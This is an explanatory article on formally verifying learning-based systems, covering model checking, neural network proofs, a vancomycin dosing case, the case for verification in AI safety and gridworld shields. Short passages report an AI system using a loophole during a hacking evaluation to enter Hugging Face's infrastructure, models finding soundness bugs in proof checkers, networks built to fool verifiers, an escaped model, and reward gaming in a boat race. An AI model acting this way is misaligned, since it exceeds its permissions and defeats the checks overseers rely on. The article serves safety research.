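# Formal verification of learning-based systems, from gridworlds to real deployments

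## What it means to verify a system that has learned

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. It began with ordinary computer programs. In the late 1960s researchers wrote the proofs by hand, and a very short program could take several pages. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis working independently in France, published an automatic method called model checking, in which an algorithm searches through the states that a system can reach. *Model Checking*, the paper that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award, describes how hardware and software companies adopted the method for circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

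A learning-based system contains at least one part, usually a neural network, that engineers trained on data rather than programmed by hand. Driverless cars contain such parts, and researchers have built others for aircraft collision avoidance and drug dosing. These systems are harder to verify than hand-written programs, partly because of what training produces and partly because of where people want to use them.

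### The form of the guarantee

Every verification result has four parts: a model of the system, an environment model (a mathematical description of the world in which the engineers assume the system will act), a specification (the requirement, in a precise formal language) and a proof procedure, which may be an algorithm or a person working with a program that checks each step. The result establishes that the requirement holds in every case, provided that the system behaves as its model describes and the world stays within what the environment model allows. Logicians write this as S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, where S is the system model, E is the environment model and Φ is the specification.

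*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), for example, verifies a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. The system model is the trained network, which takes in the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight every 12 hours and outputs a dose. The environment model is a patient whose body acts as one well-mixed volume and clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. The specification is that the concentration never rises above a limit, C_safe. The proof combines an automatic solver with Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof).

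Sirman and colleagues set aside more accurate models of vancomycin in the body, which have several compartments, to keep the proof tractable. Their theorem is therefore about patients modeled with one compartment, and the proof doesn't show how closely real patients match that model. In his part of the Turing Award paper, Sifakis asks for a "faithful" model, meaning one with a checkable link to the real system, so that anything proved about the model also holds in reality. Engineers can generate an exact logical model of a circuit from its design description, but nobody can do that for a kidney or a road junction.

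### Proof and testing

The usual alternative is to run the system many times and count failures. If the trials are independent and the system fails with probability p on each one, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not a much stronger claim.

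Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe real software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers repair it, meeting the same standard of evidence takes another 5,635 failure-free demands by their calculation. This target was modest because the reactor also had a simpler backup system. Aircraft control software has to meet a much stricter one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight would take about 10^10 hours, or more than a million years, on a single test unit. With 10,000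 units running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

These calculations also depend on assumptions. In the reactor case, all parties accepted that a simulator could produce demands with the same statistics as real ones, and that someone could tell a correct response from a wrong one. The first assumption is doubtful for a system that will encounter new streets or new patients, and it does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

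A proof covers every case in the model, no matter how rare the case is or who is looking for it. A test runs the real system, including its rounding errors, bad sensors and anything else missing from the model, so it makes sense to use both kinds of evidence. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, draws a similar contrast between testing, which gives no formal guarantee, and verification, which gives one but scales badly and often cannot handle requirements about meaning, because these are hard to write as formulas. Statistical methods fall between the two and give guarantees that hold only with some probability.

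### The vocabulary of verifiers

Most automatic verifiers search for a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the requirement fails. As Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, the tool takes the model together with the negation of the specification and looks for a case that satisfies both. If it can show that there is none, the requirement holds. If it runs out of time or uses an approximation too coarse to decide, the answer is "unknown". Counterexamples also show an engineer where the fault lies, and Clarke reports that some people use model checkers only to get them.

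A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Neither is much use without the other, because a program can be sound by always answering "unknown" and complete by always answering "proved".

The simplest way to be both is to visit every state of the model and check it. This works for small models, but the number of states grows exponentially as the model gains parts, a problem called state explosion. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid has 100 possible positions, and five robots have 100^5, or ten billion, joint positions. In general, n processes with m states each can have m^n states together. According to Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, the fastest cache memory of one ordinary processor core has about 2^512,000 states. Emerson estimates that plain enumeration can handle around a million states.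 Compact symbolic representations, which handle huge sets of states at once, have made it possible to check some designs with more than 10^120 states, but only where the states have enough regularity to exploit.

The other main remedy is abstraction, which replaces a large model with a smaller one that covers every behaviour of the original. A proof that nothing bad can happen in the smaller model therefore also holds for the original. However, a counterexample found in the smaller model may be impossible in the original. For example, suppose a machine repeatedly passes through two "moving" states and then a "stop" state. If an abstraction merges the two moving states, the step between them becomes a step from the merged state to itself, so the model can move forever without stopping. The verifier then reports a counterexample that the real machine cannot produce. Clarke and colleagues call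 such counterexamples spurious, and a common technique uses each one to refine the abstraction before trying again.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its list of input numbers x by a table of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed function to each result. In much verification work, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer then computes ReLU(Ax + b), and its output is the next layer's input. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU.

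Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks side by side, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One of them has only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise. This one-line proof shows that the network returns the maximum of its inputs. The neighbouring network has the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that its purpose is "less clear". In three tests its output is close to the maximum: inputs of 3 and 2 give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. Inputs of 100 and 0 give 107.9, a much larger error that the first three tests did not reveal. It occurs because the sum inside one of the three units is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and removes a correction of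 −8.4 that would have brought the output back to 99.5.

A person can verify a network with three units by hand. Each unit is either on or off, so there are at most eight patterns, and within each pattern the network is a linear formula. A thousand units allow up to 2^1,000 patterns, and network verification algorithms are largely ways to avoid checking every one.

A person proving a program correct, even a large one, can follow the programmer's plan. In a sorting program, for example, each pass of the loop might put the smallest remaining item next, so after k passes the first k items are in order. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the data but produces no such plan, so a person verifying the network has only the weights to work from.

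It is also often unclear what to prove. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People therefore prove properties they can write down. The most common is a robustness property, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Other properties require that a loan decision ignore the applicant's gender, or that a small network agree with the large one it replaces.

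### Three objects of proof

Verifying an AI system can mean proving something about the learned function, about the closed loop, or about the ordinary software and hardware that run them. The learned function is a fixed map from inputs to outputs and does not involve time. The closed loop is the controller together with the physical system it steers, analysed over time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists separate annual competitions for the first two, one for trained networks and one for control systems that contain networks, where the specification is about the states of the physical system.

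The vancomycin study shows how the learned function and the closed loop fit together. Write f(c) for the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, and κ for the highest concentration that one unit of drug produces in a given patient. The property of the network is:

for every c up to C_safe, c + κ·f(c) ≤ C_safe.

The network property does not involve time or a sequence of doses, and it is linear in the network's output, so an automatic solver can handle it. The closed-loop theorem, which Sirman and colleagues proved in Rocq, is that the concentration stays below C_safe at all times, after any number of doses. The theorem follows from the network property by induction. If the patient's concentration starts below the limit, the network property ensures that the next peak is also below it. As long as doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the concentration is again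 below the limit when the next dose is given, and the argument repeats.

The theorem treats the network as a function of concentration alone, with the other four inputs fixed at the patient's initial values. Two of those inputs, temperature and white cell count, change during treatment. Sirman and colleagues argue that fixing them is harmless because the property concerns only concentration. But the dose also depends on temperature and cell count, so their argument needs the network property to hold at every temperature and cell count the patient may reach.

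Neither result covers the software and hardware around the network. If the program that passes the sensor reading to the network uses the wrong units, both proofs still hold, but the patient gets an overdose. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system. Those requirements are about objects, distances and rules, but a vision network's input is pixels.

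### Five measures of distance

How far a small result is from a deployment depends on at least five things, and progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on another. For example, the vancomycin theorem holds for unlimited time, but only for a network with five inputs.

1. Size of the learned part, in neurons or parameters. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the benchmarks in the main network verification competition range from a few hundred to a few million parameters, against hundreds of billions in large language models.

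2. Size of the input, meaning both how many numbers enter the network and how wide a range of values the proof covers. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. A robustness proof for such an image usually covers only a tiny region around it.

3. Richness of the property. A bound on one output is at the poor end, and "the patient recovers" is at the rich end. The vancomycin property rules out overdoses and nothing else, so a controller that never gave any drug would satisfy it.

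4. Realism of the environment model. A gridworld, a small simulated world of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time, can be its own exact model. A one-compartment patient is a rough sketch of a person, and a city street is harder still.

5. Fidelity to the machine that runs the system. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers treat them as exact functions on the real numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that ONNX, the standard file format for networks in this field, has no formal semantics, so the file does not fully settle which mathematical function the proof is about. The gap is open to abuse: *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks built so that the deployed version differs from the full-precision one, and they mislead every sound verifier its authors know of.

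## Why formal verification expertise is argued to be needed for AI safety

A person has to decide whether a one-compartment model of a patient is close enough to a real patient, because a verifier cannot. A person also has to choose the property to prove and check that the proof applies to the program that will run. Some researchers and funders argue that AI safety needs many more people trained for this work. Their argument has four premises: tests miss rare and adversarial failures; AI now produces code and other artefacts faster than people can inspect them; anyone can check a proof without trusting its author; and few people know how to choose good models, assumptions and specifications. Even if all four are true, the same money and people might do more for safety elsewhere.

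### Failures that tests miss

The reactor and aircraft calculations above concern hand-written software, and learned components are even harder to test. In their systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa judge traditional testing insufficient for machine learning models because the models' behaviour is complex, depends on data and is not always deterministic.

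Attackers add to the problem because a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in a million years may be the first thing they find, and AI has made the search much easier. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes a system running on OpenAI's models that found a security loophole during an evaluation of its hacking ability. The system used the loophole to get into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

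The case against relying on tests alone is strong, but a proof covers only conditions inside its environment model. The vancomycin theorem covers every sequence of doses that the controller can produce, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't cover a nurse who gives an extra dose an hour later. Advocates sometimes claim that proof covers everything that tests miss. According to an opinion piece in Defense One (2025), a proven system will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined".

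A good example supporting the piece's argument comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers used proofs to protect a quadcopter's flight software, and expert teams then tried to hack it and failed. But this was conventional software, and the threat was intrusion, which is fairly easy to define. The result is little evidence that proofs would work for a vision network that has to recognise pedestrians.

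### More output than people can read

In October 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work has historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take 25 years.

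AI writes both proofs and ordinary code in volumes too large for human review to be the safeguard. But people can still read the statement of what a proof establishes, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

This premise mostly concerns the software around a model. Nobody could audit a large network's weights by reading them even when AI wrote very little code, so the recent growth in AI-written code doesn't change that problem. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay addressed to philanthropic funders, predicts that AI-enabled hacking will outpace defence for some time and argues for using formal methods to harden critical software against it, but does not claim that they solve AI safety in general.

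### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A proof assistant applies the same rules to every proof, even one from an AI system that is trying to mislead its users. People can therefore check the proof without guessing whether the system is honest or what it is hiding, whereas most other ways of overseeing a powerful AI system involve some guess of this kind. When an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it supplied machine-checkable proofs, which, as Tech Policy Press points out, anyone can download and verify in minutes.

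Relying on a machine-checked proof requires trusting the checker. The funding essay reports an attempt to break five popular verification tools, Z3, Rocq, Kani, Verus and ACL2, using a frontier AI model. It reports confirmed soundness bugs, which let a tool accept false claims, in all of them except ACL2. This anecdote doesn't show that any important published proof is wrong. But an AI system rewarded for producing accepted proofs would have a reason to look for such bugs, so the essay proposes paying people to find them first.

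People also have to trust the theorem's statement. Mathematicians usually agree on how to state a famous open problem long before anyone solves it, but an engineer who wants to prove that a car is safe has no agreed statement to start from. The argument for human expertise is strongest here, because checking a proof doesn't reveal whether it proves the right requirement.

### What the experts have to choose

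Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry divide the problem of verifying AI into five challenges. Their running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A neural network detects objects in the camera's images, and a controller applies the brakes. While moving, the car must keep a safe distance from every other road user and object on the road.

The first difficulty is modeling the environment, which verification engineers traditionally allow to do anything within stated limits. This works badly on a road, because other drivers could do so many things that some crash is always possible, and the verifier reports many failures that would never happen. Tighter limits may exclude behavior that does occur. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest using probabilities where engineers can estimate them and allowing any behavior within the limits elsewhere. They also want algorithms that work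 out the weakest assumptions under which the car is safe, so that the car can monitor those assumptions while driving. Such methods work in simple cases, but nobody knows all the variables that matter on a street, and models of human drivers are poor.

Specification is the next challenge, since nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian. One proposed way round this is to specify the behaviour of the whole car and derive from it what the network has to get right. If the network mistakes a parked van for a lorry and the car still brakes in time, the mistake may not matter. Machine learning engineers are used to treating labelled data as the specification, but a data set gives correct answers only for a finite list of examples, and a formal specification has to cover every possible input.

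They then turn to modelling the learned system itself. The networks in their versions of the braking example had up to 60 million parameters, so a verifier needs a much smaller abstraction. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, and a proof about an earlier version of the network may not apply to the updated one unless the engineers allowed for the change or repeat the verification as the system learns.

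The fourth challenge is to make verification algorithms scale. The obvious approach is to verify each component separately and combine the results, but this requires a specification for every component, including the vision network. The fifth is to design systems that are correct by construction, so that less remains to be verified afterwards. Methods for this are at an early stage and depend on progress in specification and verification.

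Faster solvers would therefore help with only part of the list. The rest requires someone who knows some logic, probability, control engineering and machine learning, and enough about the application area, such as roads or kidneys, to notice a bad assumption.

A dispute over guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to require proofs about powerful AI systems, shows how much can depend on the choice of specification. A critic objected that proving a piece of DNA safe would take years-long simulations of whole human bodies. A reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* called this a straw man, because the proposal was to check only whether someone is using DNA synthesis to make something harmful. The first specification is plainly out of reach, while the second may be feasible but still requires a definition of "harmful".

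### How scarce the specialists are

The evidence for a shortage is mostly testimony from people in the business. Galois, a company that does verification work for clients, compares the field to a "guild craft" in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, with verified systems that are rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. In *High Voltage*, a project description, Galois blames a "human bottleneck", made worse by fragmented tools, for leaving millions of lines of old C code in critical infrastructure unverified. These descriptions are plausible, but Galois benefits if governments and foundations believe them.

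A shortage of experts is also only one explanation for why so little software is verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three: the tools may not exist, using them is costly, and people may not adopt the verified code. COBOL, a programming language still common in finance and government, is an example of the first problem. To verify a program, engineers need a mathematically precise definition of what each expression in the language means, and old languages may not have one. More specialists could write that definition and build the tools, but they couldn't make a bank adopt the verified code.

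The shortage may be most acute among people who know both formal methods and current AI. The funding essay identifies problems with candidates at every career stage who might lead a large programme. Senior researchers would be nearly impossible to recruit quickly, and many of them are sceptical of AI. Successful mid-career professors can't easily take leave. New professors would put tenure at risk, and doctoral students lack experience and connections. Mathematicians are another option, but they are used to deep proofs from few axioms, while security work needs proofs that are broad, shallow and very specific.

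### Proposals for training and funding

The same essay makes the most detailed proposals. One is a research fellowship with sites on several continents, where fellows would learn to use AI-assisted verification on critical systems and then take the skill home. The reasoning is that hospitals and banks in Morocco, India and Mexico run vulnerable software too. A summer school would teach AI and AI safety to people who already know formal methods. An online course of two to three months would train working software engineers. It would have to teach critical review as well as tools, because beginners struggle to tell a valuable machine-written proof from a worthless one.

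Other proposals would make better use of existing specialists. A company or city could apply for a team of three or four engineers to harden one of its systems, and funders could pay for libraries of specifications that many projects can reuse.

A short course could probably teach an engineer to run the tools and catch obvious nonsense. It seems much less likely to teach someone to choose an environment model for a car, because that choice draws on many fields. Adam Chlipala, a professor of formal methods, argues for slower training in a comment on the essay. He would bet that individual US research groups each produce more people who are very well trained for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined, and he sees the recent turmoil in US academic funding as an opportunity for donors. The essay's author agrees that doctoral programmes are valuable. Chlipala has an obvious interest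 in the answer and offers no figures, but the fellowships are young and mostly train people for other kinds of research.

Some public and philanthropic support already exists. The US National Science Foundation has a programme on safe learning-enabled systems, and the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* brought the programme's researchers together with a wider group working on AI safety. A centre at RAND, the US policy research organisation, conceived and funded High Voltage, a project in which Galois and Math, Inc. are to test AI-assisted verification on real infrastructure code.

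Other work concerns the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) invites public discussion of a study on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers data centres meant to protect AI models from the most capable states. It recommends formal methods for their most critical components, including the protocols that connect secure zones.

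### If AI can write the proofs

AI systems already write proofs. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could bring verification into wide use within years instead of decades, and Galois expects it to cut some tasks from person-years to person-days. After the Anthropic project, these forecasts look reasonable, at least for ordinary software. A doctorate takes years, so someone who starts learning to write proofs by hand today may finish after the skill is no longer needed.

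The usual reply is that verification experts' work will move to specifications and audit. Much of what existing software is supposed to do can be found only in old emails, bug reports and the memories of the people who built it. An AI system that sees only the code can't tell which behaviour is intended and which is an accident nobody noticed, and the software's operators may not know either. Mike Dodds of Galois makes this point in *Specifications Don't Exist*.

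Chlipala thinks this difficulty will fade. If engineers want to replace the control software for one process in a nuclear power plant after the people who understood its requirements have retired, reconstructing those requirements would be dangerous guesswork. He expects AI to redesign the entire plant instead, so the specification can be about producing electricity safely and the old component's requirements no longer matter. Another commenter argues that specification is easy if people draw the boundary in the right place. Specifying all of Linux is very hard, but specifying a sandbox is easy because the requirement is just that no program inside it can write to a file outside it. Given a model of the machine, everything between the program and the file is an internal detail for the proof to handle.

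The sandbox example is a good one because a file is either inside or outside. But the sentence leaves out reading files and sending data over a network, and someone has to notice that, because a program could do a lot of damage without writing to any outside file. With the power plant, nearly all the difficulty is in defining "safely". Moving the boundary outwards can remove many obscure technical requirements, but people still have to work out what they want from the system.

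AI can also draft specifications and search for the cases they miss. But people who accept a draft they can't evaluate are trusting the AI again, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. So the objection seems right about training people to write proofs by hand, but much weaker against training people to judge what a proof means. It is hard to say how many such experts the world would need. Each could handle more systems with AI's help, but easier proofs would also make many more systems worth verifying.

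### Whether other safety work is worth more

A funder might accept all of this and still prefer to fund something else. The best available comparison is in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). *Expert Survey* invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105 in technical research on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three responded, and each rated only the areas they knew.

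Raters scored an area's importance by how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored tractability by how strongly they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance and tractability scores and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings of each kind.

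| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 45 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 72 | Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |

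Eleven people rated formal verification. If two of them had each given one more point for both importance and tractability, it would have ranked 44th instead of 54th, so its exact rank means little. But the top fifteen areas all scored 17 or more, and a couple of changed votes would not have raised formal verification to that level. These experts clearly preferred evaluation and monitoring to formal verification.

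They also disagreed sharply about work close to verification. Verifiable architectures divided them more than any other area, with a variance of 2.97 for tractability, where the maximum possible on a five-point scale is about 4. The average of 3.33 therefore reflects a split between people who thought $10 million would achieve a lot and people who thought it would achieve very little.

Two features of the survey bias it against formal verification. It closed in March 2025, long before AI wrote proofs on the scale of the Anthropic project, so its tractability ratings are probably too low for ordinary software. It also focused on large language models. Proofs about learned parts are most developed for other kinds of AI, including robotics and vision systems, but all four areas covering those systems received too few ratings to rank.

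Some of the value of verification may also be counted under other headings in the survey. Respondents rated the importance of access control at 4.75, and supply-chain security and confidential computing at 4.57 each, among the highest scores in the survey. All three depend on software and hardware that formal methods could help secure. Their tractability ratings were low, between 2.75 and 3.43, which suggests that these areas need more than $10 million and two years.

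*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concedes that AI safety gives no unique reason to harden infrastructure, since nearly everyone benefits from it and many people outside the field already want it. The essay argues for extra spending because a superintelligent system could justify protection that no ordinary criminal or hostile state would. For example, a model that had escaped its developers' control might find it harder to take over if the power grid were hardened beyond what is cost-effective today. How much this adds to the case for hardening depends on how likely such a system is and whether it would need to attack the grid.

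The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the *Expert Survey*, recommends in its summary that governments sponsor training to relieve the shortage of specialised talent. That advice covers AI reliability and security as a whole, and if training followed the survey's rankings, most new trainees would go into evaluation and monitoring. The rankings are less useful to someone who already has ten years' experience of formal proof, because the survey measured what $10 million would achieve in each field, not what one person would lose by changing fields.

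## Proving a policy safe in a gridworld

In a small enough gridworld, a person can carry out every step of a verification by hand. The model is exact and the equations are short. The numbers that show whether a policy is safe can also be used to block dangerous moves while an agent is still learning.

### The model and the requirement

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and some of the cells contain water that would destroy it. The standard model for this kind of problem is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states (here, the robot's possible positions), a starting state, a set of actions (the moves), and a probability P(s, a, s′) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

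A policy π picks an action in each state. It can be a hand-written table or a neural network. The difference hardly matters in a gridworld, because an engineer can run the network once for every cell and record its actions in a table. Fixing the policy turns the Markov decision process into a Markov chain, which has a single probability distribution over next states for each state.

The requirement is that the robot reach the goal without entering the water, with probability at least 0.98. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for such requirements, this is

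P≥0.98 [ ¬water U goal ]

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot has to stay out of the water until it reaches the goal, and it has to get there eventually. A robot that never moves stays dry, but its probability of success is 0.

### Solving for the probability

Let x(s) be the probability of success from state s under policy π. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is the goal;
- x(s) = 0 if s is water, or if the robot can never reach the goal from s;
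- x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′) for every other state, summing over all next states s′.

The last equation averages the chances of success after the next move, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The rule about unreachable goals is needed because, for a robot that stands still forever, the last equation would become x = x, which any number satisfies.

Suppose the short route includes four steps beside the water, with a 0.01 chance of slipping in at each. Working backwards from the goal, we find that the probability of success before the last exposed step is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. One step earlier it is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, then about 0.970, and at the start of the route it is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The short route therefore fails the requirement, while a detour with only one exposed step passes with a success probability of 0.99.

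To find the best policy, replace the average for the chosen action with the largest average over all available actions:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

These are called Bellman equations. If the robot chooses between the two routes at the start, the maximum there is 0.99. If it were below 0.98, no policy could meet the requirement. The minimum is 0.961, so some policies fail to meet it.

These verdicts depend heavily on the assumed chance of slipping. At 0.005 per step, the short route passes with a safety probability of 0.9801, and at 0.03 even the detour fails. The calculation is correct in each case, but someone has to measure the actual chance of slipping.

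Programs called probabilistic model checkers set up and solve such equations automatically. One of the best known is PRISM, which Marta Kwiatkowska's group developed at the University of Birmingham and later at Oxford, according to *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012). Another is Storm. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), Volk, Heck and colleagues demonstrate it on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states. The query Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"], where F means "eventually", returns a 0.631 probability of winning under best play.

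Volk and colleagues then let the probability of each face of the die lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6. The best achievable winning probability now ranges from 0.43, with the die probabilities least favorable to the players, to 0.80, with the most favorable. They remark that this small change to the die matters much more than the players' strategy.

The solver's settings can also affect the result. For large models, the solver refines an approximation repeatedly and stops when the answer seems close enough. When the tutorial loosens Storm's precision from one in a million to 0.1, the winning probability comes out as 0.582. A requirement of at least 0.6 would then appear to fail, although the players can meet it.

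### Gridworlds as tests

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used gridworlds to test agents rather than to prove them safe. They designed nine environments, each at most ten cells by ten, to illustrate eight safety problems. The agent learned from a reward, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, scored how well it did what the designers wanted. They trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment.

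In a boat race, the agents received a reward whenever they entered certain tiles moving clockwise. They learned to move back and forth over a tile instead of completing laps. In another environment, the agent had to cross a lava lake by a bridge that moved one cell between training and testing. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost a point for each step, so a direct run would have scored well above zero. A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

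A proof would not have prevented either failure by itself. A proof that the boat's policy earns a high reward would be correct, but high reward was the wrong requirement. A proof that the agent crosses the bridge safely on the training map would not cover the map with the moved bridge, which is a different Markov decision process. Leike and colleagues left formal verification out of the suite because it was harder to express as a gridworld, but they called for it as a complement to testing, since a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

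### Shields that rule out the hazard

In a third environment, an island surrounded by water, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. A shield can prevent this because it blocks dangerous actions from the start of training, whatever policy the agent has.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield by treating safety as a game against the environment. The algorithm begins with every state that doesn't yet violate the requirement. It removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. From each remaining state, at least one action keeps the agent inside the set no matter what the environment does, and the shield allows exactly those actions. Engineers can put the shield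 before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one.

Their water tank example shows why the repeated removal matters. The tank must stay below 100 litres, water flows in at up to two litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres before it can close again, since the outflow may be zero. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limit, but opening the valve could bring it to 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

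Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for robots in two gridworlds, giving the algorithm a precise model of the grid each time. Building the shield took two seconds for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, and 0.6 seconds for a robot on a 15-by-9 grid with another moving robot. Only the unshielded robots were penalized for breaking the safety rules, and the shielded ones also tended to learn faster.

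This kind of shield allows no risk. In the delivery example, the robot could slip on either route, so the shield would block both, and a robot able to wait at the start would wait there forever.

### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of reaching the hazard that any later choices could achieve. The shield then allows action a only if

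δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose the delivery robot can't wait and has to pick a route. The short one has a risk of 1 − 0.961, or about 0.039, and the detour has a risk of 0.01. With δ = 0.5, the left side for the short route is about 0.0197, so the shield blocks it. With δ = 0.25 the left side is 0.00985, and the shield lets the robot take a route that fails the requirement. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 blocks nothing.

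This rule doesn't use the requirement's 0.02 risk limit. Checking each step against that limit wouldn't work either, because every step on the short route has a risk of only 0.01, but the total is 0.039. A shield for a probabilistic requirement has to account for risk over the whole run.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can keep every policy safe and also leave every safe policy alone. In a small example, a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to the hazard, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous door in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 0.5, which is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. A shield acts on what happens in the room the agent has entered, with no information about what the agent would have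 done in the other. If the shield allows the dangerous door in both rooms, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks that door in either room, it interferes with a policy that takes the door only there and was already within the limit.

Their solution restricts the agent's freedom to keep the guarantee. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices from a log of the agent's behaviour, one at a time. It keeps an addition only if the worst total risk possible under the allowed actions stays within the limit. In the two-room example, it would accept the dangerous door in whichever room came first in the log and reject it in the other.

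One test used a drone delivery grid with 1,859 states and a risk limit of 0.2. An agent trained without regard to safety had a 0.24 probability of ending in a bad state. The zero-risk shield removed the danger but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed 66% and brought the risk to exactly 0.2. A variant of the δ rule allowed everything, so the risk stayed at 0.24. The largest grid tested had about 87,000 states. The guarantee depends on the engineers knowing the whole Markov decision process.

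### When the states no longer fit

The simplest kind of model checker stores at least one number for every state. Five robots on a ten-by-ten grid have ten billion joint positions, which take 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A sixth robot raises this to eight terabytes.

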